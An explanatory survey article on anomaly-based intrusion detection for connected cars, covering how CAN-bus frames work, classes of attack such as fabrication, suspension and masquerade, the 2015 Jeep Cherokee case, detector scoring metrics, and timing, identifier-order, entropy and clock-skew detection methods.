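# Anomaly-based intrusion detection for connected and autonomous vehicles: speed, overhead and accuracy

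## How do a vehicle's computers communicate, and what can an intruder do?

Anomaly-based intrusion detection methods for vehicles learn what normal message traffic looks like, inside a car or between cars, and raise an alarm when the traffic departs from that pattern. A detector has to react quickly, run on modest hardware and seldom be wrong, and these requirements conflict. How much they conflict depends on the volume and regularity of the traffic, and on how little of it shows who sent each message.

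### Control units and their shared wires

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one or a few functions. One handles the anti-lock brakes, another the engine, and others the power steering, lights and wipers. The ECUs depend on one another's measurements. Stability control, for example, needs the steering angle, which the power-steering unit measures.

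*SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on vehicle network security, describes how carmakers in the 1980s ran separate cables between the ECUs that had to exchange data, and the wiring grew very complex. In 1986 the German supplier Bosch released the Controller Area Network (CAN), which replaced those cables with a single pair of wires shared by many ECUs. Every ECU on this shared line, called a bus, receives whatever the others send.

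A car usually has more than one CAN bus. The engine and brakes might be on one, for example, and the doors and air conditioning on another. A gateway is an ECU that connects several buses and passes only selected messages between them, so it can serve as a barrier. But messages can bypass the gateway through another device that is connected to two buses, as the radio was in the best-known attack on a car.

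### What a frame contains

ECUs exchange data in short messages called frames. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) defines the fields of a standard data frame, in the order in which they cross the wires:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start of frame | 1 | Marks the beginning, so that receivers can align their clocks |
| Identifier | 11 | Names the content and sets the priority |
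| Remote request bit | 1 | Separates a frame that carries data from a request for data |
| Control field | 6 | Gives the number of data bytes; two bits are spare |
| Payload | 0 to 64 | Holds the data, up to eight bytes |
| Checksum and delimiter | 16 | Lets receivers detect corrupted bits |
| Acknowledgement | 2 | Lets any receiver confirm that the frame arrived intact |
| End of frame | 7 | Marks the end |

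With a full payload, the fields add up to 108 bits. At CAN's top speed of one million bits per second, sending this frame takes little more than a tenth of a millisecond. The actual time is slightly longer because the sender inserts an opposite bit after every five identical ones to keep the receivers synchronized. An extended format has a 29-bit identifier and otherwise works in much the same way.

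The payload encodes signals, which are individual values such as speed or temperature. For example, an engine computer can send engine speed, vehicle speed and the odometer reading in one frame, and the accelerator and brake pedal positions in another (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020, *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*). Carmakers keep these encodings secret and vary them between models, so an outside researcher can record every bit on the bus without knowing which ones represent speed.

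### Priority, repetition and errors

Two ECUs sometimes start sending at the same moment. CAN resolves the collision using the two electrical states of its wires, dominant (0) and recessive (1). If one ECU sends a 0 while another sends a 1, every ECU on the bus reads a 0. Each sender reads the bus as it sends, and one that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops at once and tries again later.

Suppose the frame for wheel speed has identifier 32 and the frame for temperature has identifier 85. As 11-bit numbers these are 00000100000 and 00001010101. The first four bits match, so both ECUs keep transmitting. At the fifth bit, the wheel-speed unit sends a 0 and the temperature unit sends a 1. The temperature unit then stops transmitting, and the wheel-speed frame continues undamaged and without delay. This process, called arbitration, always gives the bus to the frame with the lowest identifier.

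Most frames also repeat at fixed intervals. A typical frame reports a current state, such as speed or pedal angle, rather than an event, so receivers need regular updates, and an ECU that misses one can use the next. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the speed frame is sent every 0.05 seconds and the pedal frame every 0.01 seconds. Usually only one ECU sends a given identifier. Frames that lose arbitration have to wait, which shifts the timing slightly, but it remains regular enough for many detectors to rely on.

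The network also has a defence against faults. Any ECU that detects an error in a frame, such as a checksum that does not match, transmits an error frame. This begins with six identical bits in a row, which the inserted opposite bits prevent in a valid frame. Every other ECU detects this pattern and discards the damaged frame, and the sender transmits it again. Each ECU keeps two error counts, one for sending and one for receiving. A failed transmission generally adds 8 to the sending count and a successful one subtracts 1. When either count reaches 128, the ECU can no longer interrupt others with its error frames. When the sending count reaches 256, the ECU enters a state called bus-off and disconnects itself, so that one broken part cannot block the whole network.

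This error detection works extremely well against noise and worn-out hardware. Bosch calculates that fewer than one corrupted frame in about 21 billion escapes notice. The measures behind the "very high level of security" promised in the specification's introduction address accidental errors. *Detecting Masquerade Attacks in Controller Area Networks Using Graph Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the checksum detects accidental corruption but not deliberate manipulation. An ECU that sends a false speed also computes a correct checksum for it, so the frame passes the check.

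A frame also doesn't contain its sender's address. Bosch left addresses out so that a carmaker could add an ECU without changing the software of the others. The identifier describes what the data mean, and each receiver uses it to decide whether the frame is relevant. In normal operation only one ECU sends a given identifier, but this is a convention that the protocol doesn't enforce. A brake controller that receives a wheel-speed frame therefore can't check whether the wheel-speed unit sent it. Cho and Shin (2016), in *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, add that eight data bytes leave little room for a cryptographic proof of origin. Serag and colleagues trace most of CAN's weaknesses to causes that newer in-vehicle networks share, so switching to one of those networks is not a simple fix.

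### Messages between vehicles

Connected vehicles also broadcast by radio. A vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) message, known in the United States as a basic safety message, gives the sender's position, speed, acceleration and heading so that nearby vehicles can avoid a collision. *SALT-V* (2025), a proposal for authenticating these broadcasts, assumes ten messages a second and a range of 300 metres. According to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026), vehicles send the European equivalent one to ten times a second, depending on how they are moving and how crowded the radio channel is. At ten messages a second, a car moving at 108 km/h travels three metres between messages.

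Unlike a CAN frame, a V2V message carries proof of where it came from. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the North American scheme, in which each enrolled vehicle holds a set of short-lived, pseudonymous certificates. These show that the vehicle is a legitimate participant without revealing a lasting identity. The vehicle signs every message with its current certificate, and receivers verify the signature before they act on the content. A transmitter outside the scheme cannot produce a valid signature, and timestamps help receivers detect recorded messages that are rebroadcast.

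A signature proves that the sender holds valid credentials and that nobody has altered the message on the way, but not that the sender is where it claims to be. An intruder who has taken over a properly enrolled car, or tampered with its sensors, can make it send false positions with valid signatures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) covers five kinds of such misbehaviour: a position that never changes, a true position shifted by a fixed distance, a random position, a random speed, and correct values sent late. Late values were correct when measured, but after a one-second delay, a car travelling at 108 km/h is 30 metres from its reported position.

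### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

The public learned of these weaknesses in July 2015. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive took control of functions in a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while it drove along a highway, as Fortune (2015) reported. The driver, Wired writer Andy Greenberg, had agreed to the test. PBS News Hour reported that the two men turned up the stereo, started the wipers and cut the engine.

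*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint notice published the following year by the FBI and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gave a more restrained account of what the researchers could do. The radio module combined entertainment with wireless connections and had access to two CAN buses. At any speed, the researchers could affect the door locks, turn signals, rev counter, radio, air conditioning and satellite navigation. The notice lists engine shutdown, disabled brakes and interference with the steering only for speeds of 5 to 10 mph, which seems to conflict with press accounts of the highway drive.

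According to its own chronology, the manufacturer, FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, had known of the flaw since January 2014, when an outside firm tested the radio and found a communications port open by mistake. The company knew of no case outside research in which the flaw had been exploited and held that it was not a safety defect, but agreed to a recall at the regulator's request. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the recall at 1,416,832 vehicles, of which owners and dealers had updated nearly 99% by July 2017.

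Few attacks have been confirmed outside research. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports on a Swedish study of 413 automotive software flaws from January 2022 to September 2024. Only 17 automotive flaws from that period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Car theft is a clear motive for such attacks, and *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) notes that thieves have stolen cars with forged CAN frames.

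### Fabrication, suspension and masquerade

Cho and Shin sorted attacks on a CAN bus into three classes, which differ in what happens to the genuine frames. Later work has largely kept their scheme. A false speedometer reading can illustrate all three classes. Verma and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced one in a real car, making the speedometer show its maximum while the car ran on rollers. In the example used here, a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its speed frame repeats 20 times a second. The intruder already has access to the bus and wants the dashboard to show 200 km/h.

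| Situation | Speed frames per second | Speed in the frames | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 20 | 50 km/h | A steady 50 |
| Fabrication | 40 or more | A mixture of 50 and 200 | Unsteady, or stuck at 200 |
| Suspension | 0 | None | Frozen or blank |
| Masquerade | 20 | 200 km/h | A steady 200 |

In a fabrication attack, the intruder adds forged frames while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. If the forged frames report speed, for example, the speed identifier appears too often and its values contradict one another from one frame to the next. Fabrication also includes bursts of frames with random content and floods of high-priority frames, which win every arbitration and crowd out other traffic.

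A suspension attack stops a legitimate ECU from sending its messages. The intruder can withhold a reading this way but cannot choose its value. The attack also affects any other ECU that needs the missing reading, and it shows up on the bus as the absence of an expected frame.

In a masquerade attack, the intruder both silences the genuine sender and sends forged frames in its place at the expected times, so the number of frames per second looks normal. The only remaining evidence is in the frames' content, such as a speed of 200 km/h that does not match the wheel and engine speeds, or in physical traces of the ECU that sent them. The attack is harder to carry out because, according to Cho and Shin, the intruder must control two ECUs instead of one. It is still a practical concern, since they report that the Jeep's brakes responded only to a masquerade. The collision-prevention system involved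 switched itself off when forged frames appeared alongside genuine ones.

Published data sets do not always follow these definitions. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) notes that widely used data sets include attacks labeled as masquerade or spoofing in which the genuine frames are still present. By the definition above, those are fabrication attacks, which are much easier to detect. Even the Oak Ridge masquerades are partly artificial, because the team recorded a fabrication attack on the real car and then deleted the genuine frames from the recording.

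### How researchers score a detector

A detector judges one item at a time. The item may be a single frame, a V2V message or a window, meaning a stretch of consecutive traffic that receives one verdict. Each verdict is right or wrong in one of two ways, so a test yields four counts. Here is an invented test of 1,000 windows, 100 of which contain an attack:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) |
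| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%. Recall is the share of hostile items it flags, TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%. Precision depends on both the detector and how common attacks are, so it can be very different on the road than in the test.

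Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 93.5% here. That sounds good until one notices that a detector which never raised an alarm would score 90%. Researchers therefore prefer two other summary scores. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 225 = 0.71

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 0.68

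MCC ranges from −1 (every verdict is wrong) to 1 (every verdict is right), and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it can be badly misleading. Koltai and colleagues ran a published detector on a data set where it scored an F1 of 0.80 but an MCC of 0.00. A detector that flagged everything would get similar scores on a test made up mostly of attacks. Koltai and colleagues also found that a widely cited paper had apparently swapped its true positives and true negatives, which inflated its scores, and its authors confirmed the inconsistency. The same swap in the table above would raise F1 from 0.71 to 0.96 but leave MCC at 0.68, because the MCC formula treats the two counts alike.

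## Why look for anomalies instead of known attacks?

Carmakers can defend a CAN bus against forged frames in four main ways. They can search the traffic for signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks. They can specify what each ECU may send and treat anything else as suspicious. They can make ECUs attach a cryptographic proof of origin to their frames. Or they can use anomaly detection, which relies on a model learned from normal traffic.

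| Defence | Needs | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Descriptions of known attacks | Regular updates | Attacks that nobody has described |
| Specification | The carmaker's message definitions | Expert work on every model | False values within the permitted limits |
| Authentication | Secret keys in the ECUs | Payload space, computing time, changes to ECUs | False data from a hijacked ECU with a valid key; floods of frames |
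| Learned model | Recordings of varied normal driving | False alarms | Attacks that resemble normal traffic |

### Signatures and specifications

A signature can be very simple. Mechanics' tools test ECUs with special diagnostic messages that should not appear on the bus of a moving car, so a detector can raise an alarm whenever one does. Miller and Valasek built a detector around this rule before their Jeep demonstration and added a check on how often each message appears. According to *Network intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle network* (Dupont, den Hartog and colleagues, 2019), they had noticed that every known injection attack used either diagnostic messages or ordinary messages sent faster than normal. In the speedometer example, the frequency check would catch the fabrication attack but miss the masquerade, which keeps the usual number of frames.

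Signatures cause few false alarms because harmless traffic rarely matches them. But somebody has to discover an attack before anyone can write its signature, and a small change to the attack may stop the signature from matching.

A specification needs no examples of attacks. It lists the permitted identifiers, the range of each value and the interval between frames, and anything outside those limits triggers an alarm. Dupont and colleagues report that a complete specification can produce as few false alarms as signatures do and still catch new attacks. One such rule follows from the convention that only one ECU sends each identifier. *STC-IDS* (2022) describes a system in which every ECU monitors the bus for frames that carry its identifier but that it did not send. A pulse on the bus then overwrites the forged frame. However, every ECU has to take part, and redesigning ECUs is expensive.

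The larger obstacle is that the message definitions are secret, so outsiders can rarely write a full specification. Even a full specification would probably allow a false speed of 200 km/h, since many cars can go that fast, unless the engineers also wrote rules about how speed must relate to other signals.

### Authentication in eight bytes

Authentication would deal with forgery more directly. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key and the frame's content to compute a short string of bits, the message authentication code, and transmits it with the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the frame if the results differ. An intruder without the key can't compute the code but could record a genuine frame and resend it later, so each frame also needs a freshness value, usually a counter.

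The authentication code and freshness value have to share an eight-byte payload with the data. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes software standards, has a scheme for this called SecOC. One profile in its *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol*, 24Bit-CMAC-8Bit-FV, uses 24 bits of authentication code and 8 bits of freshness value, which together fill half the payload. A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026), in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, point out that the specification cites 64 bits as sufficient, which would leave no room for data. An ECU can put the code in a second frame, but that doubles the traffic.

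Serag and colleagues argue that key management is even harder on a shared bus. If a group of ECUs shares one key, an intruder who hijacks any of them can forge frames from all the others. If each pair has its own key, the sender must transmit the same reading once for every receiver, so a speed frame with five receivers would go out 100 times a second instead of 20. Public-key signatures, which V2V messages use, would avoid both problems, but they need more computing power than most ECUs can spare.

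Authentication is still feasible on classical CAN in some cases. Diagnostic sessions are rare and don't normally happen on the road, so extra frames and slow calculations do little harm, and each ECU can have its own key. For everyday traffic, Serag and colleagues favour a central monitor that holds a different key for each ECU and checks frames for all receivers. If the authentication code is inside the frame itself, the monitor can force an error before a frame with a bad code ends, and every receiver then discards that frame.

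CAN FD, a newer version of CAN, can carry 64 data bytes per frame. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha filled these with 46 bytes of data, a 2-byte counter and a full 16-byte code. In simulation, their circuit added about 1.3 millionths of a second per frame. They then recorded torque commands from a scripted highway drive on a laboratory bus and replayed them during braking. An unprotected receiver acted on every replayed command, while the protected one rejected them all and still accepted every genuine command.

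After a restart, the protection may make the receiver reject up to 1,536 genuine frames while its counter catches up, which would take about 15 seconds at 100 frames a second. Saving the counter more often cuts the loss to 24 frames but wears out the memory sooner. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) warns that rejecting genuine messages is itself dangerous because the car's control loops depend on them.

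No authentication scheme can guarantee that messages from an ECU are true once an intruder has taken it over. A hijacked brake controller can report false values with a valid authentication code, and Serag and colleagues find that the security extensions of newer networks don't stop insiders either. Detecting the false values requires comparing them with other data from the car, such as its wheel speeds and deceleration, so even a fully authenticated bus would need some kind of detector.

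### Anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers

A true anomaly detector trains on normal traffic alone. *IDSForge* (2026), a study of general computer networks, describes the usual design, in which the detector scores how far new traffic departs from what it has learned and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In cars, *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) applies the idea to each identifier separately, so an intruder who uses a legitimate identifier may still stand out against that identifier's usual behaviour.

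A supervised classifier trains on labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. Researchers often call this anomaly detection too, but the classifier learns what separates the two sets of examples, which makes it closer to an automatic way of writing signatures. If the attack examples include only floods and random frames, the training doesn't teach it to recognise a masquerade. According to *NetVAD* (2026), most modern intrusion detection systems still work this way.

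Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, run a supervised classifier and an anomaly detector side by side. The classifier examines single frames and was more than 99.9% accurate on floods, random frames and spoofing, all of which were in its training data. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained only on harmless traffic, it rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the error gives the anomaly score. It was more than 99% accurate on attacks absent from its training data. But it uses only the order of identifiers, so it would have no basis for detecting a masquerade that left that order unchanged.

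Some detectors fall between the two approaches because researchers train the model on normal traffic but use attack examples to choose its threshold. Since the threshold was chosen using those attacks, the model's score on them is weaker evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

### Does the case for anomaly detection hold up?

The case for anomaly detection is that in-vehicle traffic is regular, few real attacks are on record, vehicles stay in use for many years, and a detector can listen to the bus without changes to every ECU.

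Automotive network traffic is largely regular. Dupont and colleagues cite early work that found it far more structured than office network traffic, with fixed formats, bounded values and predictable timing. But frames can arrive slightly early or late, some ECUs send messages only when something happens, and a short recording may not include an emergency stop or an icy road. A detector trained without examples of these may treat them as attacks.

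Regular traffic also makes a specification easier to write, so it doesn't favor learning over specification. The main reason to prefer learning is that message definitions are secret. The case for learning is therefore stronger for university researchers and outside suppliers than for a carmaker, which has its own definitions. A carmaker could write rules for everything those definitions cover and use learning for the rest, such as how signals change together on the road.

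Few real attacks are on record. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) compiled the list of 18 attack types in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* from 34 research studies. This shortage makes it hard to write signatures of what criminals do, and just as hard to test anomaly detectors, because their designers have to invent the attacks. The shortage may matter less if very different attacks share simple traits, as Miller and Valasek found with their two checks.

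Cars commonly stay on the road for more than a decade, so a defence that needs no list of attacks is attractive. But over that time parts wear, garages replace ECUs and software updates alter the traffic, while the detector's model of normal traffic stays the same unless someone retrains it. *IDSForge* lists this kind of ageing among the main weaknesses of anomaly detectors on general networks. A connected car that can download a retrained model can also download new attack signatures, which removes some of anomaly detection's advantage. Authentication hardware also ages. At 100 frames a second, the memory in Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's prototype would wear out in about eight years, although a better layout could roughly quadruple that.

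The strongest practical argument is probably that a listening device is easy to add. Liu and colleagues consider detectors more practical than encryption or ECU authentication because detectors leave the network unchanged and add no traffic. This holds for most designs, but Dupont and colleagues describe one that adds traffic by regularly querying an ECU and timing its reply. A car with several buses also needs a listener on each, or one at the gateway. A device that reads only complete frames can't detect an intruder corrupting a few bits to force an ECU off the bus, and can at best detect that the ECU has stopped transmitting.

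These premises justify putting a detector on the bus that doesn't depend entirely on known attacks. They don't favor anomaly detection in particular, because a listening device can also check messages against signatures or a specification. They don't establish whether a learned model finds new attacks reliably.

### The objection of Sommer and Paxson

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) raised the best-known doubt about anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper on computer networks in general. They wanted to explain why operators rarely used learned anomaly detectors, despite years of research and the success of machine learning in other fields. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new things. A spam filter works well because it learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly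 detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspect. They concluded that learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks. They also pointed to the great variety of normal traffic, the serious consequences of errors and the shortage of good test data.

*Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) compares two supervised neural networks with a one-class support vector machine on a widely used collection of network traffic. The neural networks recognised familiar attacks well but lost much of their recall on new ones. The support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal traffic and is trained without attacks, held up better. So the objection applies strongly to supervised classifiers and less clearly to true anomaly detectors. However, the "new" attacks in tests like this are ones researchers already know but leave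 out of the training data, and a truly new attack might look much more like normal traffic.

Network traffic in cars varies much less than in the networks Sommer and Paxson had in mind, which weakens their objection. But the objection also gains force because a wrong reaction at speed can hurt someone and recordings of real attacks are even scarcer. Unusual traffic may come from an intruder, a failing sensor or a driver swerving around a deer, and an anomaly score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. An alarm caused by a failing sensor can still be useful, since a driver would want to know about the fault.

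### Detection compared with prevention

Serag and colleagues assessed the whole range of CAN defences in a systematic review of 150 papers. They kept only the earliest paper on each idea, so the totals count distinct ideas more than publications. Of the 107 papers that propose defences, 88 mainly protect integrity, meaning that messages are genuine and unaltered. Only 5 mainly protect availability, meaning that messages get through, even though attacks on availability are often easy to repeat on other vehicles. The researchers describe four ways to disrupt communication through the CAN controller, and find no effective defence against any of them if the intruder can send individual bits instead of whole frames.

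A defence counts as "effective" here only if it prevents the attack, covers most of its variants and most kinds of intruder, and has at least a published analysis of how it would work on CAN. It must also place no more than a moderate burden on the ECUs, bus traffic and the existing hardware and software.

Many of the learned detectors use what the review calls content inspection, which means checking what frames contain. This method detects attacks but does not stop them. Its coverage of false data is also limited, because judging whether a reported speed is plausible requires a model of how the car behaves physically, and a complete model is not yet feasible.

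Requiring a detector to prevent attacks is demanding, because detection alone doesn't stop them. A detector can meet this requirement if it is paired with a device that destroys suspicious frames before they end, as the central authentication monitor does. Serag and colleagues consider this workable for some detectors that identify the sender by its electrical signal or timing, because these detectors have low false-positive rates. With a less reliable detector, the same device would destroy genuine frames.

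### What researchers had built by 2023

Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, searched for research on anomaly detection in vehicles published between January 2013 and September 2023, and kept 203 of the 2,160 articles they found. They set out to exclude supervised models. CAN traffic was the most common subject, with 78 studies, followed by vehicle sensor readings with 27 and camera images with 26. The most common method, used in 41 studies, was the long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences. It predicts the next values in the traffic, and a large error suggests an anomaly.

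Most of the studies trained on data from real vehicles, but the anomalies came from many places:

| Origin of the anomalies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Random changes to recorded data | 48 |
| Attacks that researchers carried out while recording | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| Anomalies generated by an algorithm | 24 |
| Real anomalies, mostly potholes and other road damage | 11 |
| No clear explanation | 50 |

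None of the studies used data from a real-world attack. Spotting random changes is a fairly easy test for a detector, since an intruder with a purpose would choose plausible values.

Even so, one system scored 100% on every measure for forged engine-speed and gear messages. It predicts the traffic with neural networks and passes the prediction errors to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that normally learns from labelled examples of each class. If it did so here, the review included a partly supervised system although it was meant to exclude them, which shows how hard it can be to separate supervised systems from the rest.

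Other researchers could check few of these results because only 9 of the 203 studies had published their models. Twenty-one studies reported only accuracy, and just 18 reported detection latency, which ranged from 0.06 to 6,000 milliseconds. Solaas and colleagues define detection latency as the time from the start of an anomaly to its detection, but the lowest figure is shorter than the time CAN needs to transmit one full frame, so it can only be computing time. They also found that nobody had tested any of the models in real-world use.

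## What do in-vehicle detectors measure, and what does each miss?

A detector on a CAN bus can use a frame's arrival time, its identifier's position in the stream, its electrical signal and its payload. Most designs use only one or two of these, so they miss attacks that don't alter the ones they use. Arrival times are the easiest to use because they require no special hardware or knowledge of what the payload means.

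### Timing and frequency

Suppose a frame is due every 10 ms and an intruder adds a forged copy between each genuine frame and the next. Frames with that identifier then arrive about every 5 ms. The simplest timing detector records when each identifier last arrived and raises an alarm if the gap before the next frame with that identifier is less than half the usual one. Pollicino, Stabili and Marchetti (2023), in *Performance comparison of timing-based anomaly detectors for Controller Area Network*, rebuilt eight published timing detectors and found that two papers from 2016 had both proposed this rule.

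In the example, the limit is 5 ms. The gaps before and after a forged frame add up to about 10 ms, so if the frame lands off-centre, one gap is shorter than 5 ms and the alarm sounds. If it lands exactly in the middle, both gaps are about 5 ms, and whether the alarm sounds depends on tiny variations in the timing of the genuine frames.

Counting frames avoids this problem. In *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021) measured how long the last six frames with an identifier took to arrive. Six frames span five gaps, normally 50 ms here. Their best setting raised an alarm when the span fell below 3.5 normal gaps, or 35 ms. As the attack begins, the span drops to 45, 40, 35 and then 30 ms, so the alarm comes 15 ms after the first forged frame.

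Blevins and colleagues also tested a gap rule, which raises an alarm when three of the last six gaps are under 44% of the average. That limit is 4.4 ms in the example, so the rule would miss a steady stream of 5 ms gaps. It still reached an F1 of 0.986 in their test, close to the 0.990 for counting, because the forged frames in their recordings came immediately after genuine ones, producing one tiny gap and then one of nearly normal length. The best limit depends on how the intruder spaces the frames. The researchers used the attack recordings to choose both limits, and a carmaker without such recordings would have to guess them.

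Two other detectors in the same test fitted a probability distribution to the gaps and flagged improbable ones. Neither got above an F1 of 0.28. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the gaps may vary too little for this approach to work. But these detectors needed three suspicious gaps in a row, while the gap rule needed three out of six. Three in a row should be rare when tiny gaps alternate with nearly normal ones, so the low scores may be due more to this condition than to the use of probability distributions.

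To catch suspension attacks, a detector has to look for gaps that are too long. One of the eight designs raises an alarm when an identifier has been absent for a set multiple of its usual gap, with the multiple tuned for each identifier. Another design can also block forged frames. If a frame arrives early, the receiving ECU holds it until its due time, and if a second frame with the same identifier arrives in the meantime, the ECU processes neither, so it discards the genuine frame along with the forgery.

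Nearly all of these rules require a small, fixed amount of computation per frame. Blevins and colleagues ran their counting detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, plugged into a car's diagnostic port. The detector learned the timing of each identifier from the car's own traffic.

Timing rules don't work for frames that have no fixed interval. This gap may be fairly small. In recordings that Cho and Shin examined, only 3 of 42 identifiers in a 2010 Toyota Camry were irregular, and none of 55 in a 2010 Dodge Ram.

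Masquerade attacks are a much bigger problem for these timing rules. If the intruder silences the genuine sender and transmits forged frames on the same 10 ms schedule, every rule above gives the same result as in normal traffic. *ATHENA* (2025), which proposes a detector based on the car's physical behaviour, calls such attacks "timing opaque" and gives timing methods almost no chance of detecting them. The switch from genuine to forged frames can leave a small trace. In Cho and Shin's laboratory, the first forged frame came 51.04 ms after the last genuine one instead of 50 ms, but a single gap that is 2% too long is well within the limits of the rules above.

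### The order of identifiers

Most frames repeat at fixed intervals, so their identifiers tend to follow one another in recurring patterns. Koltai and colleagues describe a detector that learns which n-grams, or runs of n consecutive identifiers, occur in normal traffic and treats departures from them as possible attacks.

If normal traffic contains the identifiers A B C A B D in that order, the list of normal pairs is AB, BC, CA and BD. A forged C arriving between A and B creates the pairs AC and CB, neither of which is on the list. Looking up a pair takes almost no computing, but the list can get long. The Camry's 42 identifiers allow 1,764 possible pairs and 74,088 possible runs of three. Longer runs reveal subtler changes but need more memory and a longer recording of normal driving.

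ECUs on a CAN bus don't share a clock, so the normal order of their frames gradually changes as frames from different ECUs drift past one another. A detector trained on a short recording would probably flag some of these harmless new orders.

Entropy is a cruder measure, which ignores the order and looks only at the mix of identifiers in a window:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of frames in the window that carry identifier i. H is high when many identifiers appear about equally often and low when a few dominate. The detector learns the normal range of H and raises an alarm outside it. These are calculated values for an invented window of 100 frames:

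| Traffic in the window | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Normal: ten identifiers, equally common | 3.32 |
| One of the ten appears twice as often as the others | 3.28 |
| Flood: one new identifier takes half the window | 2.66 |
| Random frames: half the window holds identifiers that appear once each | 5.48 |

Floods and random frames clearly change the entropy. The doubled identifier in the 10 ms example hardly changes it, though a simple timing rule would usually catch that attack. Entropy also depends on window size. Kim and Kim (2025), in *GUARD-CAN*, found that the average entropy of real traffic rose steeply until windows held about 50 frames and levelled off beyond 150, so values from windows of different sizes aren't comparable.

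Neither entropy nor n-gram detectors read the payload. A masquerade leaves the mix of identifiers unchanged, so entropy can't reveal it. An n-gram detector has a slightly better chance because, as Cho and Shin point out, the impersonating ECU has extra frames to send and may disturb the usual order.

### Clock skew and voltage

In a masquerade, the forged frames come from a different ECU. Each ECU times its frames with its own quartz crystal, which runs slightly fast or slow. This difference in rate is called clock skew. Cho and Shin cite a possible drift of 2.4 seconds a day, about 28 parts per million (ppm). At 28 ppm, a 10 ms gap between frames is off by only 0.28 microseconds, far too little to notice in one frame, but the error builds up over many frames.

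Cho and Shin's detector collects the frames of one identifier in batches of 20. It uses the average gap from the previous batch to predict when each frame should arrive, and then averages the differences between the actual and predicted times:

O = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [aᵢ − (a₁ + (i − 1)μ)], for i from 2 to N

N is the number of frames in the batch, aᵢ is the arrival time of frame i, and μ is the earlier average gap. The detector adds the size of O, ignoring its sign, to a running total. Plotted against time, this total forms an almost straight line:

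total = S × t + e

The slope S is the estimated skew and serves as the sender's fingerprint, t is the elapsed time, and e is the error that the line doesn't explain. On a laboratory bus, two identifiers from the same ECU both had a skew of 13.4 ppm, while one from another ECU had a skew of 27.2 ppm. The skews of four ECUs in a 2013 Honda Accord ranged from 78.4 to 265.7 ppm.

When a different ECU takes over an identifier, the slope changes and e moves away from its usual value near zero. The detector accumulates these errors, so a small but persistent change eventually counts:

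L = max[0, L + (e − μₑ) / σₑ − κ]

μₑ and σₑ are the normal mean and standard deviation of e, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Cho and Shin set κ to 5 and raised an alarm when L passed 5. Suppose e is seven standard deviations above normal. Each batch then adds 2 to L, and the third batch triggers the alarm. For a frame sent every 20 ms, three batches take 1.2 seconds. A second total does the same for errors in the other direction.

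The method needs only arrival times, so it can run on an ordinary ECU. It does more arithmetic than a gap rule, has to wait for its batches to fill, and can't fingerprint the sender of irregular frames.

Two ECUs may have nearly the same skew. Cho and Shin found a pair in the Camry whose skews differed by only 3%. They told the two ECUs apart by comparing short-term fluctuations, which had a correlation of 0.99 between identifiers from the same ECU and 0.03 between identifiers from different ECUs. This check works only if the detector has a second identifier from the same ECU to compare. Pollicino and colleagues left it out of their version because they lacked the carmaker's definitions.

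The masquerade on the real Honda was also partly artificial. Cho and Shin reprogrammed the receiver to start treating another ECU's frames as if they carried the target identifier, without silencing any of the car's ECUs. This reproduces the change of clock well but leaves out any other effects a real takeover would have on the traffic.

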